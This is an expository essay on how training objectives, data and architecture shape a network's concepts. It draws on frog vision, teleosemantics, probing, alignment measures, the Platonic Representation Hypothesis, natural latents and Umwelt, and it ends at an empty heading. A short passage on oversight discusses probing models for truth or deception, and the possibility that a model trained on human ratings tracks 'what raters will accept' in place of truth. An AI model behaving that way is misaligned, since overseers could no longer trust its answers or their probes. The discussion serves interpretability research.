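# How training objectives and data shape which concepts a model represents

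## Concepts, representations and how they are compared

An artificial neural network is a program whose behaviour depends on many adjustable numbers called weights. Training changes the weights step by step so that the network scores better at some task. The network comes to respond differently to different features of its input, such as edges in a photograph or the grammatical number of a noun. Nobody chooses most of these features by hand. Machine learning researchers don't yet know how well they can predict these features from the task and the training data. Neuroscientists and philosophers of mind have long asked versions of the same question. Animals are the natural comparison because they have evolved many different senses and ways of life.

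A *representation* is a pattern of activity in a brain or network that varies with some feature of the input and is available to later processing. The reflex that tightens a stretched muscle responds to the stretch without making that information available to the rest of the nervous system, so The Transmitter's *When do neural representations give rise to mental representations?* classes it as a mere signal rather than a representation. A *concept* is a distinction that a system represents and applies across many inputs, such as "face", "four items" or "false statement".

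### The frog and the fly

A frog hunts by sight and leaps at almost any small thing that moves like an insect or a worm, but it will starve surrounded by food that doesn't move. *What the Frog's Eye Tells the Frog's Brain* (Lettvin, Maturana and colleagues, 1959) reports recordings from single fibres of the optic nerve as objects moved in front of the frog's eye. The fibres fell into four groups, which responded respectively to sustained contrast, small convex shapes, moving edges and dimming.

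The surprising result came from the convexity fibres, which did not respond to changes in the general lighting or to the straight edge of a large dark object. They fired when the object's corner came first, and fired most for a small dark object that entered their patch of the visual field and moved about in jerks. They did not respond when the team waved a colour photograph of grass and flowers in front of the eye. They fired strongly when a fly-sized object moved across the photograph, but not when the object was fixed to the photograph and both moved together. The team was tempted to call these fibres "bug perceivers".

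That name assumes too much. The activity might stand for "fly", "food" or "small dark moving thing", and in a pond these descriptions fit nearly the same occasions, so the frog's behaviour there cannot decide between them. It helps to ask separately whether an observer could decode a feature from the activity, whether the frog uses that feature, and what the activity stands for. The last is the question of *content*, which philosophers illustrate with a frog that snaps at a passing airgun pellet. The frog has made a mistake if its signal stands for "food", but not if the signal stands for "small dark moving thing", because the pellet fits that description even though the frog can't eat it.

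According to teleosemantic theories, a state represents whatever it had to correspond to for the behaviour it guided to succeed among the animal's ancestors. Bergman (2021), in *Should the teleosemanticist be afraid of semantic indeterminacy?*, explains why the simple version of this view doesn't settle whether a frog's state represents food, flies or small dark moving things. It rules out pellets, since no ancestral frog lived off them. But ancestral frogs got food by catching flies, and caught flies by reacting to small dark moving things, so all three help explain their success.

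The philosopher Ruth Millikan settles what the frog's signal means by looking at the mechanism that receives it. As the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Teleological Theories of Mental Content* explains, the frog's prey-catching system exists to supply food, and it does so in the way it evolved to only when food is there, so the signal means "frog food, here, now". This account makes it hard to say which conditions belong in the content. For the frog's ancestors to feed successfully, the fly also had to be free of infection and no crow could be nearby, and it is hard to believe that the signal means all that. Karen Neander argues instead that a frog that snaps at a pellet is working exactly as it should, so it is odd to say it has made an error, and the content must be the small dark moving thing. Her critics reply that the same reasoning would lead further, to the pattern of light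 on the retina.

Bergman argues that the content is indeterminate, much as the border of a vague word is. Part of the evidence is that philosophers disagree even about which answer a good theory should give. Their disagreement seems weak support for a claim about frogs, but Allen, in *A Tale of Two Froggies*, gives an independent reason to expect something similar. English and the signals in a frog's nerves do very different jobs, so it would be surprising if any simple English phrase had exactly the content of one of those signals.

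### Present in the activity, or at work in it

The standard tool for decoding is a *probe*, a simple classifier that researchers train to read a chosen feature from a network's internal activity. They record the activity vector $h$ that each input produces at some layer, label the inputs for the feature, and fit weights $w$ and an offset $b$ so that the sign of $w^\top h + b$ predicts the label. They then test the probe on new inputs. High accuracy shows that the activity contains the information, but not that the network uses it. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), a review of methods for studying networks' internals, warns that activity can contain leftovers from earlier processing that no later step uses. Low accuracy is weaker evidence that the information is absent, since the probe may be too simple to extract it.

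To find out whether a network uses a feature, researchers have to change the network's activity and see whether its output changes. *Causality ≠ Decodability, and Vice Versa* (Huang and Chang, 2025) tested this in a vision transformer, a network that keeps one vector of activity for each patch of an image and a summary vector from which it reads its answer. The network was trained to count black shapes on a grid. In the final layers, a probe could read the total count from the vectors of patches that held a shape with over 90 per cent accuracy, yet replacing those vectors with ones from an image with a different count did not change the answer. In the middle layers, the probe did much worse on those vectors, but replacing them could change the answer from one to two. These results show that a feature can be easy to decode but unused, or hard to decode but used. They come from one network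 and twenty pairs of very plain images, so they don't show how often either happens.

The gap between what a probe can read and what a model uses also appears for truth, a concept that matters for supervising AI. *Decodability is Not Causality* (Tiwari, Davis and colleagues, 2026) applied a published truth probe to Gemma-2-9B-Instruct, a language model from 2024, under instructions to answer factual questions wrongly. The team used a sparse autoencoder, a second network built for the purpose, to split the model's activity into thousands of separate features. They ranked these features once by how closely each lined up with the probe, and once by how sensitive the model's choice between "True" and "False" was to it. Only 12 of the top 100 appeared in both rankings. Removing such shared features flipped between 13 and 27 per cent of the answers, depending on how many the team removed. Removing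 features that only the probe favoured flipped 6 per cent, and removing random ones flipped 1 per cent. When the rankings came from one half of the statements and the test from the other, the shared features flipped about 12 per cent and the probe-only features 8.5 per cent, so the probe-only features do have a weak effect on the answers.

*How Reliable are Causal Probing Interventions?* (2024) describes two ways that interventions can go wrong. An attempt to remove a property may leave enough of it for the model to recover, or it may damage associated properties. Interventions still give more direct evidence than recordings of how a representation is used. Lettvin and colleagues recorded from frogs that lay still, so they inferred the fibres' role in hunting from the similarity between what excites the fibres and what makes a frog leap.

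The philosopher Harding has turned all three questions into a test for networks. As *Standards for Belief Representations in LLMs* (2024) reports it, a network's activity represents a property only if it carries information about the property, the network uses that information, and the activity could in principle misrepresent the property. The last condition, which the pellet example illustrates, is the contested one, and *Representation in large language models* (2025) leaves it out.

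### Evolution and training

A trained network's objective, data and architecture each have a rough counterpart in animals. The *objective* is the quantity that training rewards or penalises. For a language model, this is usually, at first, the probability it gave to the actual next word. This is *self-supervised learning*, in which the targets come from the data itself rather than from human labels. In evolution, the counterpart of the objective is reproductive success. The *data* are the examples the network trains on. For an animal, they correspond to whatever reaches its senses in its *niche*, the conditions its species lives under, including its food, enemies, habitat and social life. The *architecture* is the network's layout, meaning how many layers it has and what connects to what, and training does not change it. The counterpart is the sense organs and the plan for a nervous system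 that an animal inherits.

*Inductive bias* is a learner's built-in preference for some solutions over others that fit the data equally well. In networks it comes from the architecture, the starting weights and the training method, and in animals it comes from what inheritance and development make easy to build or learn. It matters most when the data don't settle the choice. A frog's experience in a pond, for example, does little to separate "food" from "small dark moving thing". A few layers of cells in the retina can detect the moving thing, while a detector for nutrition would presumably need far more machinery and help the frog catch few extra meals.

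An important difference between training and evolution is that training directly adjusts the weights a model uses to perceive, while evolution adjusts genomes. A genome builds a nervous system, which then learns during the animal's lifetime from signals such as pain, sweetness and surprise. These signals correlate with reproductive success but are not the same thing. So "the animal's objective" can mean either what selection favoured or what the animal's own learning rewards, and an animal can pursue the second at the expense of the first.

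The distinction between evolution and individual learning matters little for the frog's fibres. Lettvin and colleagues regarded the fibres' operations as "genetically built in", and after they cut the optic nerve, the fibres grew back to their proper places and layers in about three months. The distinction matters a great deal for a person who learns to read, since writing is far too recent for evolution to have prepared anyone for it specifically. Selection also gives much coarser feedback than training does, because a genome only leaves more or fewer copies, whereas a network gets a correction from every batch of examples. Language models blur the comparison further, because they can pick up a new pattern from a single prompt after their weights have stopped changing.

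A historical theory of content can still apply to networks. Millikan allows individual learning to take the place of natural selection. Landau and Keren (2026), in *The Concept of Representation in ML*, follow the philosopher Nicholas Shea in holding that a system with no evolutionary past can acquire contents through learning and a record of success.

### Measuring likeness

Probing requires researchers to choose a feature to look for, but they often want to know more generally whether two systems organise the world alike. They can give both systems the same inputs and compare how each arranges them, which works even for a frog's brain and a neural network, which have no units in common to match directly. *Representational alignment* is the measured similarity between the ways two systems arrange the same set of inputs. Three measures of it are common.

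- Representational similarity analysis (RSA), which comes from neuroscience, lists how far apart each system's responses are for every pair of items, then correlates the two lists.
- Centred kernel alignment (CKA) starts from similarities instead of distances. The similarity of two items is the inner product of their activity vectors. With $\bar K$ and $\bar L$ for the two systems' tables of similarities, after subtracting averages, Huh, Cheung and colleagues (2024), in *The Platonic Representation Hypothesis*, give the score as

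$$\mathrm{CKA}=\frac{\mathrm{tr}(\bar K\bar L)}{\sqrt{\mathrm{tr}(\bar K\bar K)\,\mathrm{tr}(\bar L\bar L)}}$$

- The mutual nearest-neighbour score takes each item's $k$ closest neighbours in each system, finds the share that both lists contain, and averages over the items.

Suppose system A has a single unit that responds to small dark moving things, and system B has a single unit that responds to things a frog can eat.

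| Item | Activity in A | Activity in B | Two nearest in A | Two nearest in B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fly | 9 | 9 | worm, pellet | worm, pellet |
| Worm | 8 | 8 | fly, pellet | fly, pellet |
| Rolling pellet | 7 | 2 | worm, fly | leaf, heron |
| Leaf | 1 | 1 | heron, pellet | heron, pellet |
| Heron | 0 | 0 | leaf, pellet | leaf, pellet |

RSA correlates the pairwise distances in A with those in B. With the ten pairs in order (fly–worm, fly–pellet, fly–leaf and so on), the distances are 1, 2, 8, 9, 1, 7, 8, 6, 7, 1 in A and 1, 7, 8, 9, 6, 7, 8, 1, 2, 1 in B. Both lists average 5. If we subtract 5 from every distance, the products of the paired values add up to 50 and the squares in each list add up to 100, so the correlation is 50/100, or 0.5.

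CKA first subtracts each system's average activity (5 for A and 4 for B), which leaves 4, 3, 2, −4, −5 for A and 5, 4, −2, −3, −4 for B. Because each system has only one unit, CKA equals the squared correlation of these two rows. Their products add up to 60 and the squares in each row add up to 70, so CKA is 60²/(70 × 70), or about 0.73. The nearest-neighbour score with $k=2$ is 4/5, or 0.8, because four items have the same neighbours in both systems and the pellet shares none.

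The same two systems can score 0.5, 0.73 or 0.8 for similarity depending on the measure, so a score means little unless the measure is named. CKA compares every pair of inputs, however unrelated. Huh and colleagues preferred a measure based on nearest neighbours, partly because the exact similarity between unrelated inputs, such as an orange and Bill Gates, may not matter.

Without the pellet, the two systems agree on every remaining item, and all three scores rise to 1. An experimenter who tested only with things from the pond would therefore report perfect alignment between a detector of food and a detector of small dark moving things. Landau and Keren make this point against strong readings of alignment scores, because the scores compare structure, and structure alone does not determine what a state stands for. A probe would not solve this problem either. When the pellet is included again,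 a probe with a cut-off of 7.5 reads "food" from system A without error, but a tongue that shoots out at any activity above 5 still strikes at the pellet.

### Three views, and what overseers need

There are three broad views about where concepts come from. The first is that the world determines them. Huh and colleagues propose that networks with different objectives and data are independently converging on similar representations because they are all modelling the same reality. The second is that the learner's way of life determines them. On this view, each learner has its own *Umwelt*, the biologist Jakob von Uexküll's term for the part of the world that it can sense and act on and that matters to it. The third is that concepts depend in large part on how the learner is built and on its history, so learners with the same world and the same objective can still form different concepts.

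This matters to people who supervise AI systems, who would like to look inside a model for *oversight-relevant concepts* such as truth, deception, harm or being tested. If the world fixes concepts, a capable enough model should have something close to the human versions, and the main job is to find them. If way of life fixes them, the model has the distinctions its training rewarded. A model that learned from human ratings might then track "what raters will accept" where its overseers are looking for "true". The two give the same answer on most ordinary questions, so probe scores on those questions would not show the difference. If a model's build and history determine much of what it represents, a probe that works on one model may fail on its successor even when the objective and the data have stayed the same, and overseers would have to test each new model.

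## The view that the world itself fixes the concepts

A photograph of a dog is a grid of brightness values and a sentence about the same dog is a string of letters, but the dog caused both. Such common causes are central to the Platonic Representation Hypothesis of Huh and colleagues. On their account, networks get better at their tasks by modelling whatever produces their data, so better networks end up with more similar representations. The name alludes to Plato's cave, whose prisoners see only the shadows of objects. Phillip Isola, the senior author, explains why language and vision models are similar in Quanta Magazine's *Distinct AI Models Seem To Converge On How They Encode Reality* by calling them "both shadows of the same world".

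By "reality" the team means the joint probability distribution of events in the world: how often each event happens, and which events happen together.

### Why networks might converge

Having many tasks is one pressure towards convergence. Each task and training example rules out some representations, so fewer are good enough for a thousand tasks than for ten. Predicting the next word amounts to many tasks, because the text includes recipes, court rulings and football reports. The argument covers only systems that have to do many things well. Huh and colleagues accept that a program that predicts protein structures and one that keeps a car in its lane may share very little. For a single purpose, a shortcut with little relation to reality may even work best. Researchers can test in simulation whether having many goals pushes a learner towards representing reality.

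Rosa Cao and Daniel Yamins made the same argument about brains in *Explanatory models in neuroscience, Part 2* (2024). They wanted to explain why networks trained only to label photographs could predict the activity of neurons in a monkey's visual cortex. Cao and Yamins call task A harder than task B if everything that solves A also solves B. Many different networks can tell two simple shapes apart on a grey background, but far fewer can sort photographs into a thousand categories. Their *contravariance principle* is that harder tasks have fewer solutions, so two systems that both succeed at a hard task are more likely to be alike.

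Cao and Yamins call the principle a tautology. That is true of the claim that harder tasks have fewer solutions, but it doesn't follow that those solutions are alike, since a hard task could leave only two very different designs. In *Contravariance Theory*, Yamins and Nayebi (2026) prove that solutions are alike under certain conditions. They measure how hard a task is for a layer by the smallest number of units whose nonlinear response the layer has to use. If two networks solve the task, and a linear map (plus an offset) converts one network's activity into the other's at two adjacent layers, then every unit that the task uses in the first network has its own counterpart in the second, up to a change of scale. For example, if a layer has 100 units and the task needs at least 80, at least 80 of them match. Further theorems extend a linear match at the last layer back through the earlier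 ones. But the full result applies to minimal networks, which have almost no spare units, while large models usually have many.

Huh and colleagues also argue that greater capacity pushes networks toward the same representation. If one representation is best for a training objective, two small networks may both be unable to express it and end up with different approximations, while two large ones can both reach it. But capacity alone could just as easily make networks' representations differ, because a larger network also has more ways to do the same task. Cao and Yamins suggest shrinking a network as a way to constrain it.

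Huh and colleagues address this by appealing to simplicity. Deep networks tend to find simple fits to their data, partly because developers often penalise large weights, and they argue that this tendency strengthens as networks get larger. Their argument therefore depends on the learner as well as the world, because two large networks will converge on the same solution only if the same solutions are simple for both.

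### What a contrastive learner learns

None of these pressures specifies what networks converge on. Huh and colleagues offer one candidate, which they derive for a *contrastive learner*. This kind of network learns to distinguish pairs of observations that occurred close together from pairs chosen at random.

Let $P(a,b)$ be the probability that a pair of observations from the same short stretch of time consists of $a$ and $b$, and let $P(a)$ and $P(b)$ be their overall frequencies. In training, the learner gets a genuine pair with probability $p$ and a random pair otherwise. So the pair $(a,b)$ turns up as a genuine pair with probability $p\,P(a,b)$ and as a random one with probability $(1-p)\,P(a)P(b)$. The learner gives the pair a score $g$, and the logistic function $\sigma$ turns the score into an estimated probability that the pair is genuine. The expected penalty from this pair is

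$$-\,p\,P(a,b)\log\sigma(g)\;-\;(1-p)\,P(a)P(b)\log\bigl(1-\sigma(g)\bigr)$$

Setting the derivative to zero shows that the penalty is smallest when $\sigma(g)$ equals the true share of genuine pairs among all appearances of $(a,b)$. The best score is therefore the logarithm of the odds:

$$g(a,b)=\log\frac{p\,P(a,b)}{(1-p)\,P(a)P(b)}=\underbrace{\log\frac{P(a,b)}{P(a)P(b)}}_{\text{PMI}}+\underbrace{\log\frac{p}{1-p}}_{\text{constant}}$$

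The first term is the *pointwise mutual information* (PMI) of $a$ and $b$. It is positive if they occur together more often than they would by chance, and negative if less often. The learner's score is the inner product of its two activity vectors, $f(a)\cdot f(b)$, so training pushes these inner products towards PMI plus a constant.

The same events can be observed through two senses. If each event produces exactly one picture and one sound, and no two events share either, then the pictures occur together exactly as often as the events do, and so do the sounds. Both senses therefore yield the same PMI table, so two ideal learners, one for each sense, end up with the same similarities. Their vectors may still differ by a rotation, which leaves inner products unchanged.

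Suppose four events are equally common: a wave breaks, a gull passes, a tram stops, and a bus stops. Among 64 pairs of events that occur close together, the counts are as follows.

| | Wave | Gull | Tram | Bus |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wave | 8 | 6 | 1 | 1 |
| Gull | 6 | 8 | 1 | 1 |
| Tram | 1 | 1 | 8 | 6 |
| Bus | 1 | 1 | 6 | 8 |

If events co-occurred only by chance, the expected count in every cell would be 64 × ¼ × ¼ = 4. In base-2 logarithms, the PMI of an event with itself is log(8/4) = 1. For wave with gull, or tram with bus, it is log(6/4) ≈ 0.58, and for a seaside event with a town event it is log(1/4) = −2. If the learner gets four genuine pairs for every random one, the constant is log 4 = 2, and the inner products should be 3, 2.58 and 0. Vectors with these inner products exist, with wave and gull about 30 degrees apart, tram and bus the same, and the seaside vectors at right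 angles to the town vectors. A learner with a camera and a learner with a microphone would both arrive at these angles.

With equal numbers of genuine and random pairs, the constant would be 0, and no set of vectors could have the required inner products. Huh and colleagues prove that a suitable constant exists if the PMIs of different events are close enough together.

The assumption that senses are one-to-one matters more. If the microphone can't distinguish the tram from the bus, its learner has a single vector for "vehicle", where the camera's learner has two vectors 30 degrees apart. The similarity between wave and gull doesn't change, and neither do their similarities to vehicles. So a lossy sense produces partial agreement, and Huh and colleagues concede that real senses are lossy. Touch conveys shape without colour, and no picture conveys a belief in freedom of speech. They suggest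 that the information two models' inputs share and the capacity of each model limit how far the models can align.

The derivation also covers only an idealised learner, and most language models learn by predicting words rather than sorting pairs. Attempts at broader proofs are recent and contested. In October 2026, Balestriero and LeCun published one for JEPAs, networks that learn to predict their own representation of one part or view of an input from another. A month later, *Same-State Pairs Make One JEPA Proof of the Platonic Representation Hypothesis Vacuous* (2026) disputed a proof about JEPAs.

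Huh and colleagues tested the idea on real colour data. They sampled 300,000 pairs of pixels, at most four pixels apart, from a collection of small photographs. They computed the PMI of each pair of colours and arranged the colours in three dimensions so that pairs with a high PMI were close together. For language, they put 20 colour words into short sentences such as "The color red" and arranged the words by the distances between their representations in each of two language models. After rotation and rescaling, all the arrangements roughly matched CIELAB, a standard colour space in which colours that are equally far apart look about equally different to people.

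So co-occurrence in either text or images can reflect the structure of human colour similarity. This is weaker evidence that a learner with different eyes would find the same structure, because human vision shaped both sources of data. People who see colour wrote the text, and engineers chose the colour channels of cameras to suit human vision.

### The original measurements

The hypothesis also predicts that better models should have more similar representations. Huh and colleagues tested this in 2024 on 78 vision models that are now several generations old. They gave each model the same 1,000 photographs of places and computed the mutual nearest-neighbour score with $k=10$. They also tested the models on 19 image classification tasks, counting a task as solved if a model reached at least 80 per cent of the best performance among the 78. Models that solved many tasks had more similar representations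 than models that solved few.

The choice of models allows another explanation. Seventeen were vision transformers with a range of training objectives, and one was an untrained network. The other 60 were ResNets, an older design, in two sizes. They differed mainly in the image collections they were trained on, some of which were synthetic. If the weak models were mostly the ones trained only on synthetic images, part of the trend reflects how similar the models' training images were.

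Comparing language models with vision models avoids some of this difficulty, because the two share no training images. The team used 1,024 captioned pictures from Wikipedia. Quanta Magazine reports that five vision models received the pictures and 11 language models received the captions. For each pair of models, the team compared every layer of one with every layer of the other and kept the highest alignment score. The better a language model was at predicting text, the more closely it aligned with the vision models, and the relationship was roughly linear.

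The scores reached only 0.16 out of a maximum of 1, meaning that a picture and its caption shared on average 1.6 of their ten nearest neighbours. Random neighbours would score about 0.01, or slightly more if the best pair of layers were picked, so the agreement is real, but most neighbours differ. Huh and colleagues leave open whether the remainder is noise or major differences. The trend also depends on the measure. It was very weak when Huh and colleagues used CKA, and *What Converges in the Platonic Representation Hypothesis?* (2026) finds that it weakens as the criterion for agreement gets stricter.

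Alexei Efros, who advised three of the four researchers, objects to the choice of data. He told Quanta Magazine that the Wikipedia pictures and captions contain very similar information by design, whereas much of what people see is hard to put into words, which is why they go to art museums instead of just reading the catalogue. The researchers also used a language model to shorten detailed image descriptions to various lengths, and found that alignment with the vision models rose with the length of the description. This fits their idea that shared information limits alignment, but it also means that a high score partly reflects how fully the text describes the picture.

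### Natural abstractions

The alignment researcher John Wentworth reached a similar view from physics. A gear contains a vast number of atoms, but predicting the rest of the gearbox requires only the gear's angle. In a box of bouncing balls, chaos soon destroys all information about where each ball started, leaving only the total energy, the number of balls and the volume of the box. In *Testing The Natural Abstraction Hypothesis*, Wentworth proposes that for most physical systems, the information that matters far away is much smaller than the system itself. His *natural abstraction hypothesis* adds that these small summaries are the concepts people ordinarily use, and that a wide variety of minds will learn approximately the same ones. He regards it as an empirical claim that still needs testing.

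People who share a world and a type of brain can have very different concepts. A commenter on *Testing The Natural Abstraction Hypothesis* gives the example of traditional Polynesian navigators, who follow their progress by imagining a third island and tracking its position against the stars. Some anthropologists thought this island was an emergency refuge, although it sometimes didn't exist. Another commenter finds the hypothesis more plausible for "tree" than for "justice", which probably depends on human social instincts and their evolutionary history.

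Wentworth replies that not every mind needs every natural abstraction. For example, islanders near the equator may never have a concept of snow. He claims that natural abstractions are discrete, so none is arbitrarily close to "snow" in a way that would let two people confuse them. He argues that otherwise nobody could learn a word from a handful of examples. On this account, the world determines which concepts are available, and a learner's needs help determine which ones it acquires. This would not rule out the mix-up between "true" and "what raters will accept", because human approval also affects many distant things and may itself be a natural abstraction.

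Wentworth and Lorell (2025) turn part of this view into theorems in *Natural Latents*. A *latent* is a variable that a model doesn't observe directly but uses to explain its observations. For two observations $X_1$ and $X_2$, they define two conditions on a latent $\Lambda$.

- *Mediation*: once $\Lambda$ is known, $X_1$ and $X_2$ are independent, so $P(X_1,X_2\mid\Lambda)=P(X_1\mid\Lambda)\,P(X_2\mid\Lambda)$.
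- *Redundancy*: either observation alone is enough to work out $\Lambda$, so $\Lambda=f_1(X_1)=f_2(X_2)$ for some functions $f_1$ and $f_2$.

A *natural latent* satisfies both redundancy and mediation. One example is the temperature of a gas that has settled to an even temperature throughout its container, where $X_1$ and $X_2$ are the detailed states of the molecules in two well-separated regions. The temperature is redundant because either region gives almost exactly the same value. It mediates because, once it is known, $X_1$ provides practically no further information about $X_2$. Other summaries fail one condition. A full list of the molecules' states in the first region mediates, but it can't be recovered from the second. Whether the gas is warmer than 20 degrees can be worked out from either region, but this doesn't mediate, because the exact temperature still links the two.

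The main theorem concerns two learners, Alice and Bob, who make the same predictions about $X_1$ and $X_2$. Each uses a latent that satisfies mediation, and Bob's can otherwise be anything. Wentworth and Lorell prove that Alice's latent is guaranteed to be a function of Bob's if and only if hers is natural.

Suppose Alice's latent is the temperature. Each region carries it, and Bob's latent accounts for everything the regions share, so Bob's latent must determine the temperature too. For the converse, Bob could use the complete state of either region as his latent, because each satisfies mediation. For Bob's latent to determine Alice's in both cases, each region alone must determine Alice's latent, which is the redundancy condition. If both learners use natural latents, each latent determines the other. *Stability of natural latents in information theoretic terms* gives a shorter proof of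 the central step.

The theorem tolerates small errors. In one of the paper's examples, Carol flips a coin of unknown bias 1,000 times, notes which side came up more often, and then repeats the process. Unless the coin is almost fair, she gets the same answer twice. If every bias is equally likely, the second batch leaves on average only 0.058 bits of uncertainty about the first answer, compared with 1 bit for the toss of a fair coin. Anyone who knows the coin's bias therefore has at most about 0.12 bits of uncertainty about Carol's answer.

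This guarantee is much narrower than the natural abstraction hypothesis. It assumes that the two learners already predict the same things and divide the world into the same parts, which a sceptic about shared concepts might dispute. It also covers only what someone could in principle compute from Bob's latent. If Bob stores the position and speed of every molecule on the left, his latent determines the temperature, but Bob may never have worked the temperature out or used it. Wentworth and Lorell expect many systems to use natural latents, though they offer this as an intuition, without a proof. A natural latent is the smallest variable that mediates, which should suit a system with limited bandwidth, and the largest that is redundant, which should suit one with unreliable inputs.

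Natural latents also don't always exist. Two sisters' heights are correlated because the sisters share genes and an upbringing, but you can't determine those from one sister's height. When a natural latent does exist, it may not be a compact concept. For two copies of the same book, it is the entire text.

### Reality or co-occurrence

Some philosophical critics accept that networks converge but reject the conclusion about reality. *Reality and Practice* points out that the contrastive derivation ends at a co-occurrence statistic, and treats the Platonic reading as an addition that the mathematics does not require. Drawing on Wittgenstein's later work, it proposes instead that words and pictures line up because people use them together in shared practices, which change over time. Ramidi and Scharp (2026), in *The Representational Alignment Hypothesis*, likewise accept the shared structure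 but suggest that it may reflect the conditions under which humans on Earth produce all the available data.

Huh and colleagues partly anticipate this objection. They allow that an "event" in their derivation may be any variable that indexes observations, with no further physical meaning. The joint distribution is then itself the Platonic reality. This makes the hypothesis easier to defend, but also weaker. Other formal versions assume the common source. *A Unifying Framework for Concept-Based Representational Similarity* (2026), for example, posits a hidden space that generates every observation, so its formalism cannot be evidence that such a space exists.

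Co-occurrence also depends on where a learner spends its time. In the table of waves and trams, trams and buses occur together more often than chance, with a PMI of 0.58, largely because the learner also visits the sea. A learner that never leaves town has only the 28 pairs in the lower right corner. Chance would now put 7 pairs in each cell, but the tram-bus cell still has 6, so the PMI falls to log(6/7), or about −0.22. Trams and buses now count as dissimilar, even though they run as before.

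## The view that a learner's way of life fixes its concepts

Two learners can live in the same place and still learn different statistics. A dog, a bee and a tick in one meadow have the same objects around them, but each can sense only some of the objects' features and uses even fewer. In *A Stroll Through the Worlds of Animals and Men*, Jakob von Uexküll (1934) asked readers to imagine a soap bubble around each creature, filled with what that creature alone perceives. An animal's Umwelt is everything it perceives and everything it can do.

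Uexküll's main example is the tick. After mating, the eyeless female climbs to the tip of a twig, using her light-sensitive skin to find the way up. She waits there until she smells butyric acid, which the skin glands of all mammals give off, and then she drops. If she lands on something warm, she finds a hairless spot and burrows in; otherwise she climbs back up. The mammal's shape, colour, voice and the taste of its blood play no part in this. When experimenters offered ticks other fluids behind an artificial membrane, the ticks drank anything at the right temperature.

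In the wild, the tick's few cues pick out its food almost as reliably as a concept of "mammal" would. Similarly, small dark moving things in a pond are nearly always food for a frog. In *A Foray into the Worlds of Animals and Humans*, a later translation of the same book, Uexküll describes an animal's Umwelt as a piece cut out of its surroundings. He adds that these surroundings are only our human Umwelt, so a biologist who lists what the tick ignores is listing things that humans perceive.

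Uexküll used the word Umwelt in two ways, as Feiten (2022) explains in *Jakob von Uexküll's Concept of Umwelt*. Seen from outside, an Umwelt is the set of features that an animal's senses and actions select from its environment, which scientists can identify through experiments like the membrane one. Uexküll also used the word for the animal's own view, a private world of experience that it constructs and that scientists cannot observe. Only the first meaning applies easily to neural networks. Uexküll also rejected Darwin's account of adaptation and attributed the fit between animals and their surroundings to a musical harmony in nature, whereas modern versions of his idea rely on natural selection.

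### Overlapping constraints

In *The Umwelt Representation Hypothesis*, Bosch, Sommers and colleagues (2026) propose that a system's Umwelt determines its representations. An animal's Umwelt depends on constraints such as its surroundings, sense organs, physical abilities, goals and energy supply. For a network, the constraints include the architecture, training data and objective. Two systems align where their constraints overlap, so alignment is usually partial, with some systems sharing some representations. For example, two people may both separate faces from other objects but differ in how finely they tell individuals apart, and each shares less with a fly than with the other person.

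The constraints can also conflict. Sharper vision provides more detail but uses more energy and takes more time. A person who processed the whole visual field as finely as its centre would need a brain roughly ten times larger, and a slow, detailed picture is little help against a charging predator. Some hunters still need the detail. Bosch and colleagues therefore judge a world model by how useful it is to its owner. They do not go as far as interface theory, which holds that perception evolved to guide action and need not resemble reality at all.

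Bosch and colleagues mainly argue against the "Anna Karenina scenario", in which successful networks resemble one another and unsuccessful ones each go wrong differently. Quanta Magazine traces the name to a 2021 paper, which borrowed it from the first line of Tolstoy's novel, where happy families are all alike and each unhappy family is unhappy in its own way. If the scenario holds, the differences between systems should look like noise and shrink as the systems improve. If Bosch and colleagues are right, the differences should follow from the constraints and persist among systems that are all good at what they do.

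Animals provide the clearest support for this view. A bee sees ultraviolet patterns on flowers and can't see red, but nobody considers this a failure to see as humans do. Bosch and colleagues also cite areas of the human brain that specialise after long experience with reading or Pokémon, and image classifiers that rely on texture where people rely on shape. These differences are systematic, but it is harder to show that they are all adaptive. The examples also include colour blindness, which has no obvious benefit, and differences between networks that began training from different random weights. Bosch and colleagues attribute the differences between networks to architecture, data and objective, which leaves out random starting weights.

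This view also conflicts less with the Platonic hypothesis than it appears to. Huh and colleagues exclude systems with a single purpose and expect agreement to be limited when senses lose information, so neither the tick nor a network that only detects tumours is a counterexample. The disagreement is about capable learners with many tasks. Bosch and colleagues lean towards thinking that a bee with a bigger brain and more data would still not have human representations, because its other constraints would remain. They consider this hypothetical unhelpful for explaining the species that exist. It matters more for AI, because developers keep adding capacity and data.

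### A sample that people chose

Networks with different designs, objectives and even kinds of input still agree to a surprising extent. Bosch and colleagues attribute this to the human-centred Umwelt that all of these networks inhabit. People took the photographs, mostly in places where people live and of things that interested them. They also named the categories and wrote the text. Engineers based parts of the architectures on ideas about human vision, and tuned self-supervised learning to produce representations that suit human tasks. Comparisons among these networks therefore cover only a small part of the range of possible learners.

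A shared sample can even lead learners to agree on something that isn't true of the world. Suppose dogs and children visit a park independently, and each group is there half the time. At 100 moments spread over the week, the park looks like this:

| | Child | No child |
|---|---|---|
| Dog | 25 | 25 |
| No dog | 25 | 25 |

A camera on a timer might take 100 pictures of a park, with dogs in 50, children in 50 and both in 25. That is as often as chance predicts, so the PMI of dogs and children is 0. A photographer who skips the park when it is empty takes only the 75 pictures that contain a dog or a child. Dogs still appear in 50 of these and so do children, so chance predicts both in ⅔ × ⅔ = 4/9 of the pictures. They appear together in 25 of the 75, or 1/3, so the PMI is now log₂(3/4), or about −0.42.

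Two networks trained on this photographer's pictures could agree perfectly that dogs and children tend to keep apart, and a language model trained on accurate captions of the same pictures would agree with them. This agreement would look like evidence about the park, but it would come from the photographer's habits.

Stronger evidence of agreement doesn't remove this problem if the models learn from the same kind of source. In *Plato's Key*, Cheng, Liu and colleagues (2026) tested whether one language model can use another's internal activity. For example, they gave a recipient model the words "The capital of Germany is" and replaced its activity at "Germany" with a donor model's activity at "France", which they had rotated and multiplied by a single scaling factor. Across 20 pairs of models, such swaps produced the donor's answer in a median of 41 per cent of cases. Swapping in the recipient's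 own activity for the other subject worked in 55 per cent, and control maps such as random rotations worked in at most 2.2 per cent. The models clearly arrange these facts in similar ways, but all 12 models in the study learned about capitals and authors from text that people had written.

The human-centred sample may explain the agreement, but comparisons within that sample can't separate this explanation from the Platonic one. Bosch and colleagues propose testing how far the cluster extends by training networks under less human conditions, for example on smells or echoes, with unusual architectures, or inside a robot's body. The sampling explanation would be much less plausible if these networks still grew more similar to existing ones as they improved, and more plausible if they formed their own clusters, perhaps closer to a mouse or a bat.

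No such test can escape human choices completely, since people decide what a satellite or a microphone records, but it doesn't need to. Giving one learner images from a camera on a timer is enough to separate the effect of the dogs and children themselves from the effect of the photographer's habits, even though a person set the timer.

### Sharks, dolphins and squid

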